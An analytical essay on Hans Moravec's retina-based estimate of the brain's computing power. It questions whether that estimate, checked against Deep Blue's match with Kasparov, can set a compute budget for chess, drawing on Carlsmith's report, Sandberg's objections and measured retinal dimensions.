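# Can computing estimates based on the retina set a budget for chess and other single tasks?

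## What it means to give a task a compute budget

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried over several decades to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match the human brain. His best-known answer starts from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did something like the retina's work, so he counted the computer instructions they needed and multiplied that count by the size of the brain relative to the retina. This retina-based estimate is a single figure for the computing power of a whole brain.

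Moravec came to the problem through frustration. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took this as support for his estimate of the brain's computing power, since Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with about a thirtieth of the estimated power. Whether we can use such an estimate to work out how much computing chess or any other single task needs depends first on what "needs" means.

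### Task, skill and speed

A compute budget is a number of operations per second that someone claims is enough to perform a task at a stated level of skill and a stated speed. The number means very little if any of these conditions is missing. Skill matters because almost any computer can run a program that plays chess by picking legal moves at random, but beating a club player takes more computation. Speed matters because a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one and arrive at the same move, but too late to be useful. If the fast machine takes three minutes, one a thousand times slower takes fifty hours, which is too long for a tournament game.

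In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include a standard and a deadline. One is to read new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition and, within six hours, write answers that would earn a perfect score. For chess, the input is a position and the time left on the clock, and the output is a move. A program that plays as well as Kasparov performs the task even if it chooses its moves very differently.

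A compute budget that is enough for a task may be far more than the task needs. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one such bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether 50,000 would be. Similarly, a working program shows that its budget is enough for its task, but a more efficient program might need only a tenth as much.

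Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processor busy. He warns that a real machine with enough nominal operations per second may still fail if it falls short on either.

### Running a program and training it

The budget covers run-time compute, the computing a program uses while it performs the task. It excludes training compute, the computing used beforehand to build the program, which can be far larger for programs that learn from examples. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games during training.

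Training compute is normally a total, while a run-time budget is a rate. A network that needs 10^10 operations per picture needs 10^11 operations per second to keep up with ten pictures a second. The same network could sort a photo album overnight on a much slower computer.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, expected manufacturers to train robots on big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, and then run copies of the result on modest processors.

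Training and play are harder to separate in people. A grandmaster's years of study resemble training, but they took place in the same brain that now picks the moves, and that brain keeps learning during the game. Carlsmith counts learning as one of the tasks a brain performs, so his whole-brain figures have to include computing for it. He also notes that many tasks, such as tying your shoes, require little learning once you know how to do them.

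### Two units that don't quite convert

Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is an elementary step a processor can carry out, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Most later estimates use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in a format much like scientific notation.

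MIPS is an unreliable unit because instructions differ in how long they take and how much they accomplish, and different processor families have different instruction sets. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computing textbook, describes one attempt to fix this, in which manufacturers rated their machines against a reference computer, the VAX-11/780. Everyone assumed it ran a million instructions per second. Four years later Joel Emer, who worked for the company that made it, measured it under a realistic load and found that it ran half a million. Later VAXes that ran three million instructions per second on some programs were therefore called 6-MIPS computers.

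Peak ratings, which assume an ideal mix of instructions, can mislead even more. Peak figures for Intel's i860 chip, announced in 1989, suggested that a computer built on it would be more than five times as fast as one built on a rival processor, the R3000. On a standard set of test programs, the R3000 machine was about 15 percent faster. FLOP/s came into use because supercomputer buyers cared about heavy numerical work, for which MIPS was a poor measure, but salespeople soon quoted peak FLOP/s too.

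Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared MIPS and FLOP/s across a set of computers in a 2008 report on brain emulation for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The two measures rise together fairly reliably, with a correlation of 0.79 between their logarithms, but the number of FLOP/s that corresponds to one MIPS varies between machines by a factor of at least a hundred. So if an estimate in MIPS and one in FLOP/s differ by a factor of ten, they may not disagree.

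Deep Blue's use of special-purpose chips further complicates a compute budget for chess. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reckoned that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for the job. A MIPS rating for a chess chip is a judgement about how fast an ordinary computer would have to be to match it. Moravec's rating of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue is such a judgement, and the general-purpose part of the machine ran at only about a thousand MIPS.

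### The retina

The human retina has about 100 million neurons, of five main kinds. Light-sensitive cells turn the image into signals and pass them to horizontal cells, which spread widely across the tissue, and to narrower bipolar cells. Amacrine cells link the bipolar cells to one another. Ganglion cells come last, and their roughly one million outgoing fibres form the optic nerve. The retina therefore has about a hundred neurons for every outgoing fibre, and it does a good deal of processing before any signal reaches the rest of the brain. Each fibre signals differences in light across one small patch of the image, or changes in it over time, so the retina picks out edges and motion. Vision programs do this too, which allowed Moravec to estimate how much computing the retina's work would take.

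### How a chess engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves, usually by search. It generates the legal moves in the current position, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scores the position at the end of each sequence. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then adjusts for factors such as an exposed king. The engine works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move with the highest resulting score.

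Suppose an engine can capture a knight with its queen. If it searches only its own move, it counts a gain of 3 points. If it searches one move further, it finds that a pawn can then take the queen, for a net loss of 6 points, so a quiet move that scores 0 is better.

A typical position in the middle of a game offers thirty or forty legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move for each side multiplies the number of lines by about a thousand. Engines can skip most of these lines. Once they've found one reply that refutes a move, for instance, they needn't look for others. But the number still grows exponentially with depth, and exploring these lines takes up most of a search-based chess engine's computing. Moravec credits forty years of progress in computer chess to a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, better-adjusted scores and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number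 of move sequences the machines could explore.

### What an Elo rating measures

To give chess a budget we also need a way of stating the level of skill. The usual one is the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of how they will score against each other, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. In the common version, a player rated A can expect this score per game against a player rated B:

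expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 0.91. After the game, a player who scored more than the formula predicted gains rating points, and one who scored less loses them.

Only differences between ratings in the same pool of players are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction. A rating of 2700 among human grandmasters therefore needn't match 2700 among programs that play only each other, and a rating from five-minute games needn't carry over to slow ones. Moravec's chart of computer chess climbs from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. The earliest and latest machines on it never played each other, so comparing them depends on the chain of opponents that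 connects them, and the early ratings are probably best treated as rough.

### From a whole brain to one task

A retina-based estimate gives one number for everything a brain does, including seeing, walking, talking and playing chess. If that many operations per second are enough for all of it, they are enough for chess, given the right program. Carlsmith likewise looks for a figure that is sufficient for any task the brain can perform. If sound, such a figure is an upper limit on the computing power that any one of those tasks requires.

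We can't tell from the ceiling alone how far below it a given task lies. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks, because he thought they use most of the brain's resources and the brain does them about as efficiently as possible. Chess may or may not be one of these tasks. To turn the figure for the brain into a budget for chess, we'd have to know how much of the brain's computing goes into the game and how much of that a program would have to match.

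It's easy to confuse three claims: that chess needs little computing, that people use little of their brain to play it, and that they use their brain inefficiently when they play.

The claim that chess needs little computing is about the game and doesn't depend on facts about brains. It is true if some program, even one nobody has written yet, could play at the required level and speed on a small compute budget.

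To check the claim that people use little of their brain for chess, you would want to know which tissue they use for the game and what fraction of the brain's computing capacity that tissue has. The claim could be true even if chess takes an enormous amount of computing, because a small fraction of a brain might still do that much.

The claim that people use their brains inefficiently for chess is about the ratio of the computing done by the brain tissue involved in playing to the computing a good program needs to play equally well. This ratio could be just as poor in a player who used a hundredth of the brain for chess as in one who used all of it.

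Suppose a program with a hundredth of the brain's computing power plays exactly as well as a strong player. The games would come out the same whether the player uses a hundredth of the brain and does no more computing than the program, uses a tenth of the brain and does ten times as much, or uses the whole brain and does a hundred times as much.

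## From the retina to a figure for the whole brain

### The 1998 calculation

The calculation starts with the million fibres of the optic nerve, each of which Moravec counted as one edge or motion detector. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection in a comparable video picture. He put the retina's pace at ten complete images a second. So the retina's work comes to

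1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which he took to be 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gave him 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's rate of ten repetitions a second is open to argument. Carlsmith explains that Moravec chose ten because people stop seeing separate images at roughly that rate, but Moravec granted that people still notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second. Nine years earlier, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made almost the same calculation in *Brain limits* (1989). He also allowed about 100 operations per detection but repeated them 100 times a second, so his estimate for the retina is 10^10 operations a second, ten times Moravec's.

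The 100 instructions are for a program that gives the same answer as a patch of retina, not one that simulates its cells. The program takes in the brightness of neighbouring points and calculates whether there is an edge, without modelling light-sensitive cells, bipolar cells or nerve impulses. Spread over the retina's 100 million neurons, 1,000 MIPS comes to ten instructions a second per neuron, far too few to simulate what goes on inside one.

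Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Each group gets a million instructions a second, which the programmer can use in any way that produces the right result.

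The step from retina to brain assumes that every other piece of the brain also does a job that some program could do with very little computation. Moravec knew roughly what the retina does and had programs that did something similar, but he had neither that knowledge nor such programs for most of the brain. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

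### Counting switches

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power well before he based an estimate on the retina. Moravec (2004) recalled that he first compared the brain's switching operations with those of computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations a second, which he wrote up in 1974. Moravec (1976) made a similar count in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, assuming that the nervous system has 40 billion neurons, that each is either firing or not firing, and that each can change state once a millisecond. If all of them can change independently, the system makes 40 billion yes-or-no choices a thousand times a second, or 40 × 10^12 bits per second.

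He measured his laboratory's PDP-10 computer in the same unit. Every microsecond, it carried out one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. He reduced this to 8.5 million because the order of instructions often makes no difference to the result. This put the brain ahead of the PDP-10 by a factor of a million or more. Since the PDP-10 ran about a million instructions a second, a million PDP-10s would give the 10^12 operations a second that he remembered in 2004.

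A calculation in the same essay shows how far a count of switches can overstate a computer's power. The PDP-10's processor contained perhaps 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in a ten-millionth of a second. Counted the same way as the neurons, they come to 10^12 bits a second, about 100,000 times what the machine delivered as a computer. Someone who didn't know how a PDP-10 worked would make that error, and the count of neurons could be just as far off. Moravec could only assume that the brain uses its neurons reasonably efficiently, as the few small nervous systems that biologists had traced seemed to do.

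### The visual system in 1976

The 1976 essay also contains an early version of the retina calculation, starting from the same million fibres and ten images a second. Moravec estimated that the visual part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to an image. If the cortex does as much computation for its thickness as the retina, the visual system applies a thousand operations to each image, or 10,000 a second, each covering a million points.

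A program carefully written by hand took the PDP-10 at least ten seconds to perform one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million points, so a million-point picture would take 160 seconds. Performing 10,000 operations of that size every second would need 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec lowered the figure to 100,000 machines because a program can skip operations on parts of the picture where they aren't needed.

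At a million instructions a second, spending 160 seconds on a million points works out to 160 instructions per point. In 1998 he allowed 100. His estimate of the instructions needed for a detection had therefore changed little in 22 years, and a single layer of the 1976 visual system would need about 1,600 MIPS, close to the 1,000 MIPS that he later gave the retina. The big changes in his whole-brain figure came from how he extrapolated from the tissue whose computing needs he could estimate directly to the rest of the brain.

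John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, wrote a page of objections the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He thought that skipping unneeded operations should reduce the estimate by much more than the factor of 16. He also argued that if Moravec was right, Moravec should already have been able to demonstrate brute-force vision, only very slowly. If vision takes a thousand operations on each picture, and each operation takes 160 seconds on a PDP-10, the machine can process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the newer KL-10 would need only about nine hours.

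This is a good objection. A slow computer can run any program that a fast one can, if it has the memory, so lack of speed can't explain why nobody had a program that could see, even slowly. Moravec's essay contains a partial answer, that researchers with more computing power could try out rival schemes and learn from the results. It's hard to improve a program when each test picture takes two days. This explains how speed helps researchers find the program, but it doesn't show that a thousand simple operations on each image add up to human vision, and Moravec's estimate of the computing power vision needs depends on that.

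McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times more powerful, a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if someone programmed them well enough. If he was right, the brain's size is a very poor guide to how much computing its abilities need. But McCarthy had no such program, and he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

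### Neurons or volume

In the 1980s Moravec scaled up to the whole brain from the retina alone. The 2004 account puts the retina at 10^9 operations a second and the brain at 10^13, and says he scaled by neuron count. But his figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at 10^12. The extra factor of ten may have been a compromise, since Moravec had already noted in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted by Carlsmith, that retinal neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average.

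For that reason, he switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s, and the figure rose to 10^14. Scaling by volume implies that a typical brain neuron does the equivalent of 1,000 instructions a second, compared with ten for a retinal neuron.

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the 1998 essay and *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), in which several readers raised objections and Moravec replied. Anders Sandberg, one of those readers, who later co-wrote the 2008 report on brain emulation, thought the retina was a poor sample of the brain because evolution has heavily optimised it for one job and its circuits repeat the same pattern. The retina also has to be flat, which lengthens the distances between cells, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might do much more computing. He argued that the two tissues differ too much to be compared by volume.

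Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has between 10^11 and 10^12 of them, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small".

Sandberg's own numbers imply the opposite. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by his ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS for the whole brain. If we accept that ratio, Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was ten to a hundred times too large.

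Sandberg also made a separate estimate that did come out higher. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns, small groups of around 100 neurons. If each column connects to about one in a hundred of the others, there are 10^14 links between columns. At 100 nerve impulses a second on each link and one instruction per impulse, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS. This is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but it isn't based on the retina. It's also very sensitive to rounding. Sandberg put the cortex at 30 billion cells, which makes 3 × 10^8 columns of 100. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using 3 × 10^8 would have made his answer nine times larger.

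Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. But he defended scaling by volume rather than by neuron count. He argued that two small neurons need about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favour whatever arrangement gets the most useful computing out of a given volume, however many neurons it has. One neuron with ten thousand synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, might do the work of fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

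Moravec thought his figure of 100 million MIPS could be too high or too low. Vision matters so much to survival, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the figure too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to let light through, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the figure too low. Moravec no longer believed in counting switching events such as Sandberg's impulses, because he thought what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". This objection applies equally to his own 1976 count.

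I find Moravec's case for volume only half convincing as stated in his reply, or rather, it proves less than he needs.

 

Neural tissue that takes equal resources to maintain doesn't necessarily do equal amounts of computing. An animal may keep a region that computes little per gram because that computation is very useful to it. Moravec's example of the neuron with ten thousand synapses is a reason to count synapses, and a gram of retina may not contain as many as a gram of cortex.

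Carlsmith also notes that the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, that its cells have fewer connections, and that signals mostly flow through it in one direction instead of looping back. The difference in learning seems the most important for a compute budget, because an estimate based on fixed edge detectors includes no computing for learning. Still, several retina specialists whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. One of them, Markus Meister, saw nothing particularly simple about it compared with other neural circuits.

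### How big is a retina?

We can check the ratio of 100,000, whether or not volume is the right measure. In 1998 Moravec described the retina as "less than a centimeter square" and half a millimetre thick. A piece of tissue exactly one centimetre square and that thick would have a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. For the ratio to be 100,000, a square piece of the same thickness would have to be about five and a half millimetres on a side.

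The real retina is much bigger, since it lines most of the inside of the eyeball. Lucente, Taloni and colleagues (2023), in *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, cite a study by Nagra and colleagues that measured 73 eyes by magnetic resonance imaging and found an average area of 1,363 square millimetres, or nearly 14 square centimetres. Lucente and colleagues' own geometrical estimate, for an eye 24 millimetres across with a retina that spans 243 degrees, is only 1,219 square millimetres because they assumed that area grows in proportion to the angle, which isn't true on a sphere. For the same eye, the standard formula for a spherical cap gives about 1,375 square millimetres, which is within 1% of the average from the scans.

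Thickness is harder to estimate because it varies across the retina. Carlsmith cites an average of 0.16 millimetres from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar. The tissue is thicker near the centre. *Association of Macular Thickness With Age and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* reports averages of 0.28 to 0.33 millimetres for different zones there in 486 eyes, and *Assessment of Retinal and Choroidal Measurements in Chinese School-Age Children* reports an average of 0.28 millimetres.

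A retina with an area of 1,363 square millimetres has a volume of 0.22 cubic centimetres if it is 0.16 millimetres thick, and 0.38 if it is 0.28 millimetres thick. The brain is then about 7,000 or 4,000 times larger. If we keep Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina and scale by volume as he did, the brain needs 4 to 7 million MIPS instead of 100 million. That isn't much more than the 3 million MIPS he gave Deep Blue.

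Mass gives a similar result, because nervous tissue is about as dense as water. Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina weighs 0.4 grams, but this assumes an area of 2,500 square millimetres, which is well above the measured average. With the measured area, the retina weighs about 0.22 grams. Moravec used 0.02 grams in a 2008 version of the calculation, quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*, which made the brain 75,000 times heavier than the retina.

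He chose such a small weight because the 0.02 grams cover only the retina's "processing circuitry", which in 2000 he had described as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, separate from the light detectors. But the optic nerve's million fibres come from the whole retina. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick over the whole measured area weighs about 0.14 grams. The brain is about 11,000 times heavier than that, which gives 11 million MIPS. If we leave out the parts of the retina that don't process signals, we should also leave out the corresponding parts of the brain, such as its blood vessels and long-distance wiring, which would lower the figure again.

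The correction also resolves most of the disagreement with Sandberg. With Moravec's dimensions, scaling by volume and scaling by neurons gave results that differed a hundredfold. With measured dimensions, scaling by volume gives a ratio of 4,000 to 7,000, which is within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Sandberg's numbers give for scaling by neurons.

Moravec also supported the figure of 100 million MIPS by comparing the brain's memory with that of computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, and computers have traditionally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. At 4 to 7 million MIPS, the brain would have 14 to 25 megabytes per MIPS and would no longer fit that ratio. The comparison was weak evidence anyway, because, as Moravec pointed out, fast audio processors and slow data libraries are far from the usual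 ratio.

### What newer retina models cost

The estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina may be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. According to Carlsmith, it can also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not occur, adjust to a vast range of light levels, and suppress its signals while the eye jumps.

Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the impulses that ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, send in response to natural scenes. Carlsmith worked out how much computation two of these networks would need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina's own responses across repeated showings. Batty and colleagues (2017)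 trained a two-layer network that carries information forward from one moment to the next, using recordings from primate cells. It captured about 80 percent of the variation that a model could explain.

The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 floating-point operations to predict one second of output from one cell. Nearly all of these operations are in the first layer, which many cells can share. If 2,500 cells share it, the requirement falls to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and a retina with a million ganglion cells needs 10^13 FLOP/s. For the primate network, Carlsmith estimated about 10^5 operations for each time step of 0.83 milliseconds. If every cell needs its own network, that's about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell and 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

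These figures are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's 10^9. They depend heavily on guesses about sharing. Without any sharing, the salamander network would need 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole retina, two thousand times Carlsmith's figure. The networks also handle only small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes and don't adapt to changing light, so a complete model might need more computation.

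There are better reasons to think these networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. The researchers built them to predict impulses accurately and didn't look for the smallest network that could do so. Carlsmith notes that an image classifier running at ten pictures a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network, although it takes in much larger colour pictures and names what's in them. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out should multiply the computation by ten thousand or more, if Moravec's estimate for edges and motion was right. One expert Carlsmith consulted, Barak Pearlmutter, expected that estimate to be accurate.

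The difference probably lies partly in the task. A programmer connecting an artificial retina to a living brain has to reproduce the signals that the brain normally receives, whereas a robot needs to know only where the edges are. For a compute budget, where only the result counts, Moravec's less demanding kind of program is the fairer comparison, even if his list of the retina's functions was too short. Carlsmith treats the compute-heavy networks as weak evidence for higher whole-brain figures.

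### Whole-brain figures by scaling measure

The table below multiplies three estimates of the retina's computing by the brain's size relative to the retina, on several measures. The ratios are Carlsmith's, except in the row for measured volume. His range for mass and volume is wide because it uses both Sarpeshkar's estimate of the retina's size and Moravec's much smaller one.

The energy row doesn't independently support the measured volume, because Sarpeshkar calculated the retina's energy use from its weight. The synapse row uses his figure of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith couldn't find where that figure came from. Synapse count is the only measure that scales Moravec's compute estimate for the retina to 10^14 or more for the whole brain without using his undersized retina, so anyone who wants to keep 100 million MIPS should probably argue for scaling by synapses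 instead of volume.

| Scaling measure | Brain relative to retina | Moravec's price, 10^9 instructions/s | Salamander network, 10^13 FLOP/s | Primate network, 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume, from measured retinal area | 4 × 10^3 to 7 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^17 |
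| Mass or volume, Carlsmith's range | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

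## Moravec's chess calculation and its missing quantity

The brain figures in the table run from 10^12 to 10^20 operations a second. With a range that wide, any independent check is welcome, and Moravec thought he had found one in the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov. His argument takes only a few sentences. Set out in full, it has seven steps:

1. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second.
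2. Chess programs on ordinary computers ran about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined.
3. An ordinary computer would therefore need 200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second to keep up, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS at chess.
4. The retina-based estimate for the whole brain is 100 million MIPS, about thirty times as much.
5. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well.
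6. It is plausible that Kasparov can apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth.
7. So the match supports the retina-based estimate.

Engineers could count the positions and instructions in the first two steps, and the result of the match is public. But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov, or any other player, uses the brain for chess. In a chart caption in his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) put the efficiency at 3 percent and called that figure plausible for Kasparov "(but hardly anyone else)". He didn't explain why 3 percent is more plausible than 30 percent or 0.3 percent.

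### Two unknowns in one fraction

It helps to write the relation between a brain and a task as an equation:

T = B × s × e

T is the compute budget of a program that performs the task, and B is the compute estimate for the whole brain. The tissue share, s, is the fraction of the brain's computing capacity that a person uses for the task. The efficiency of use, e, is the fraction of that tissue's computing that the program must match to perform as well as the person.

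Moravec's thirtieth is s and e multiplied together. He got it by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his brain figure:

s × e = T / B = (3.2 × 10^12) / 10^14 = 0.032

The division can't tell us how much of this comes from s and how much from e.

Moravec describes e as Kasparov's efficiency, but it also depends on how efficient IBM's engineers made Deep Blue. If someone wrote a program that played as well as Deep Blue with a tenth of the computing, e would fall to a tenth of its old value, even though Kasparov's brain had not changed.

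There is a worse problem with using the retina to set a budget for chess. The budget is B × s × e. If you found s × e by dividing Deep Blue's speed by B, then B cancels out and the budget equals Deep Blue's speed, whatever value you chose for B. In 1997, people could learn how much computing was enough for world-champion chess from Deep Blue itself, and the retina estimate added no information.

### Other brain figures fit too

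The table below repeats Moravec's division with four other estimates of the brain's computing power. Three are from Moravec himself, who raised his figure from 10^12 to 10^13 and then to 10^14 over about twenty years. The fourth is Sandberg's count of links between cortical columns.

| Brain figure, operations per second | s × e, if Deep Blue's speed was 3.2 × 10^12 |
|---|---|
| 10^12 | 3.2 |
| 10^13 | about 1/3 |
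| 10^14 | about 1/30 |
| 10^16 | about 1/3,000 |

In the first row, Deep Blue does three times as much computing as Kasparov's entire brain. That could be true, despite seeming impossible, if Deep Blue played chess inefficiently.

The other rows would have been hard to rule out before the match. One third is perhaps a little high for a brain that also has to do so much else, which is a mild reason to prefer the larger brain figures, but not to prefer 10^14 over 10^16. If Moravec had still held his 1980s figure in 1997, he could have written the same sentence with "one third" in it, and it's hard to see anything in his argument that would have ruled that out.

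His earlier writing suggests that he had no settled view of the right fraction. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that average computers were about as good as people at narrow reasoning tasks such as chess. He thought a useful robot would need a billion operations a second, a thousand times the power of the computers then on desks, so those computers did about a million. He put the brain at 10^13, so s × e for chess comes to about one ten-millionth. He meant people in general, not a world champion, which would account for some of the difference from one thirtieth. Still, the two fractions differ by a factor of about 300,000, and he seems to have found both acceptable.

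The fraction is even lower for arithmetic. In his 1998 essay, Moravec rates a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second. If the brain is worth 100 million MIPS, people do arithmetic with an efficiency below 10^-14, despite years of practice at school. By Moravec's numbers, a human skill can use the brain with almost perfect efficiency, as he assumed for vision, or with almost none. Knowing only that chess lies somewhere between the two isn't enough to derive the figure of one thirtieth.

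Moravec's remark that "hardly anyone else" could reach that efficiency also matters. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, wrote in the slides for a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, that a machine with just one of the chips seemed to play at strong grandmaster level. One chip could examine about 2.5 million positions a second, an eightieth of Deep Blue's rate. By Moravec's method, s × e for a strong grandmaster is then about 1/2,500, an eightieth of Kasparov's.

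The eightyfold difference probably comes from the way the machines play. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions, so a search program needs far more computing for a modest gain in strength. It's hard to believe that Kasparov used eighty times as much of his brain as other grandmasters, or used it eighty times as well. If the difference does come from search, Moravec's fraction depends more on how search scales than on the brain.

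The fraction also depends on how much time the players have. Hsu (1999) recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, but that none did so in a regulation game until 11 years later. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4.5 to 1.5 against a PC program in fast games but beat the same program 1.5 to 0.5 when he had more time. The same program had more than enough computing to match the same brain in fast games, but too little in slower ones.

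### How far the match should shift an opinion

None of this means that chess could never be evidence about the brain. Suppose you are undecided between brain figures of 10^14 and 10^16 and then learn that a machine doing about 3 × 10^12 operations a second has matched Kasparov. If the first figure is right, s × e is one thirtieth. If the second is right, it is one three-thousandth. So you should update your odds like this:

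odds after = odds before × P(s × e is about 1/30) / P(s × e is about 1/3,000)

Each P is the probability that you would have given to that value before you heard about the match.

If you initially thought that the fraction of the brain's computing used for chess was equally likely to be any power of ten from one millionth to 1, the two probabilities are equal and your odds don't change. Any brain figure from about 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^18 then fits the match equally well.

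You would learn more if you had already expected something near one thirtieth. The table below shows how much more, assuming your prior opinion is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. "Usual error" is the factor for which you think there is about a two-thirds chance that your best guess is too high or too low by no more than that factor.

| Best guess for s × e | Usual error | 10^14 against 10^16 | 10^14 against 10^13 |
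|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | factor of 3 | 7,000 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1/30 | factor of 10 | 7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1/30 | factor of 1,000 | 1.25 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 1/3,000 | factor of 10 | 1 to 7 | 12 to 1 |

Someone who starts with even odds between 10^14 and 10^16 and holds the opinion in the second row should end up about 88 percent confident in 10^14. With the opinion in the third row, they should end up at about 56 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent they started with. For someone who expected one three-thousandth, the same match favors Sandberg's figure over Moravec's.

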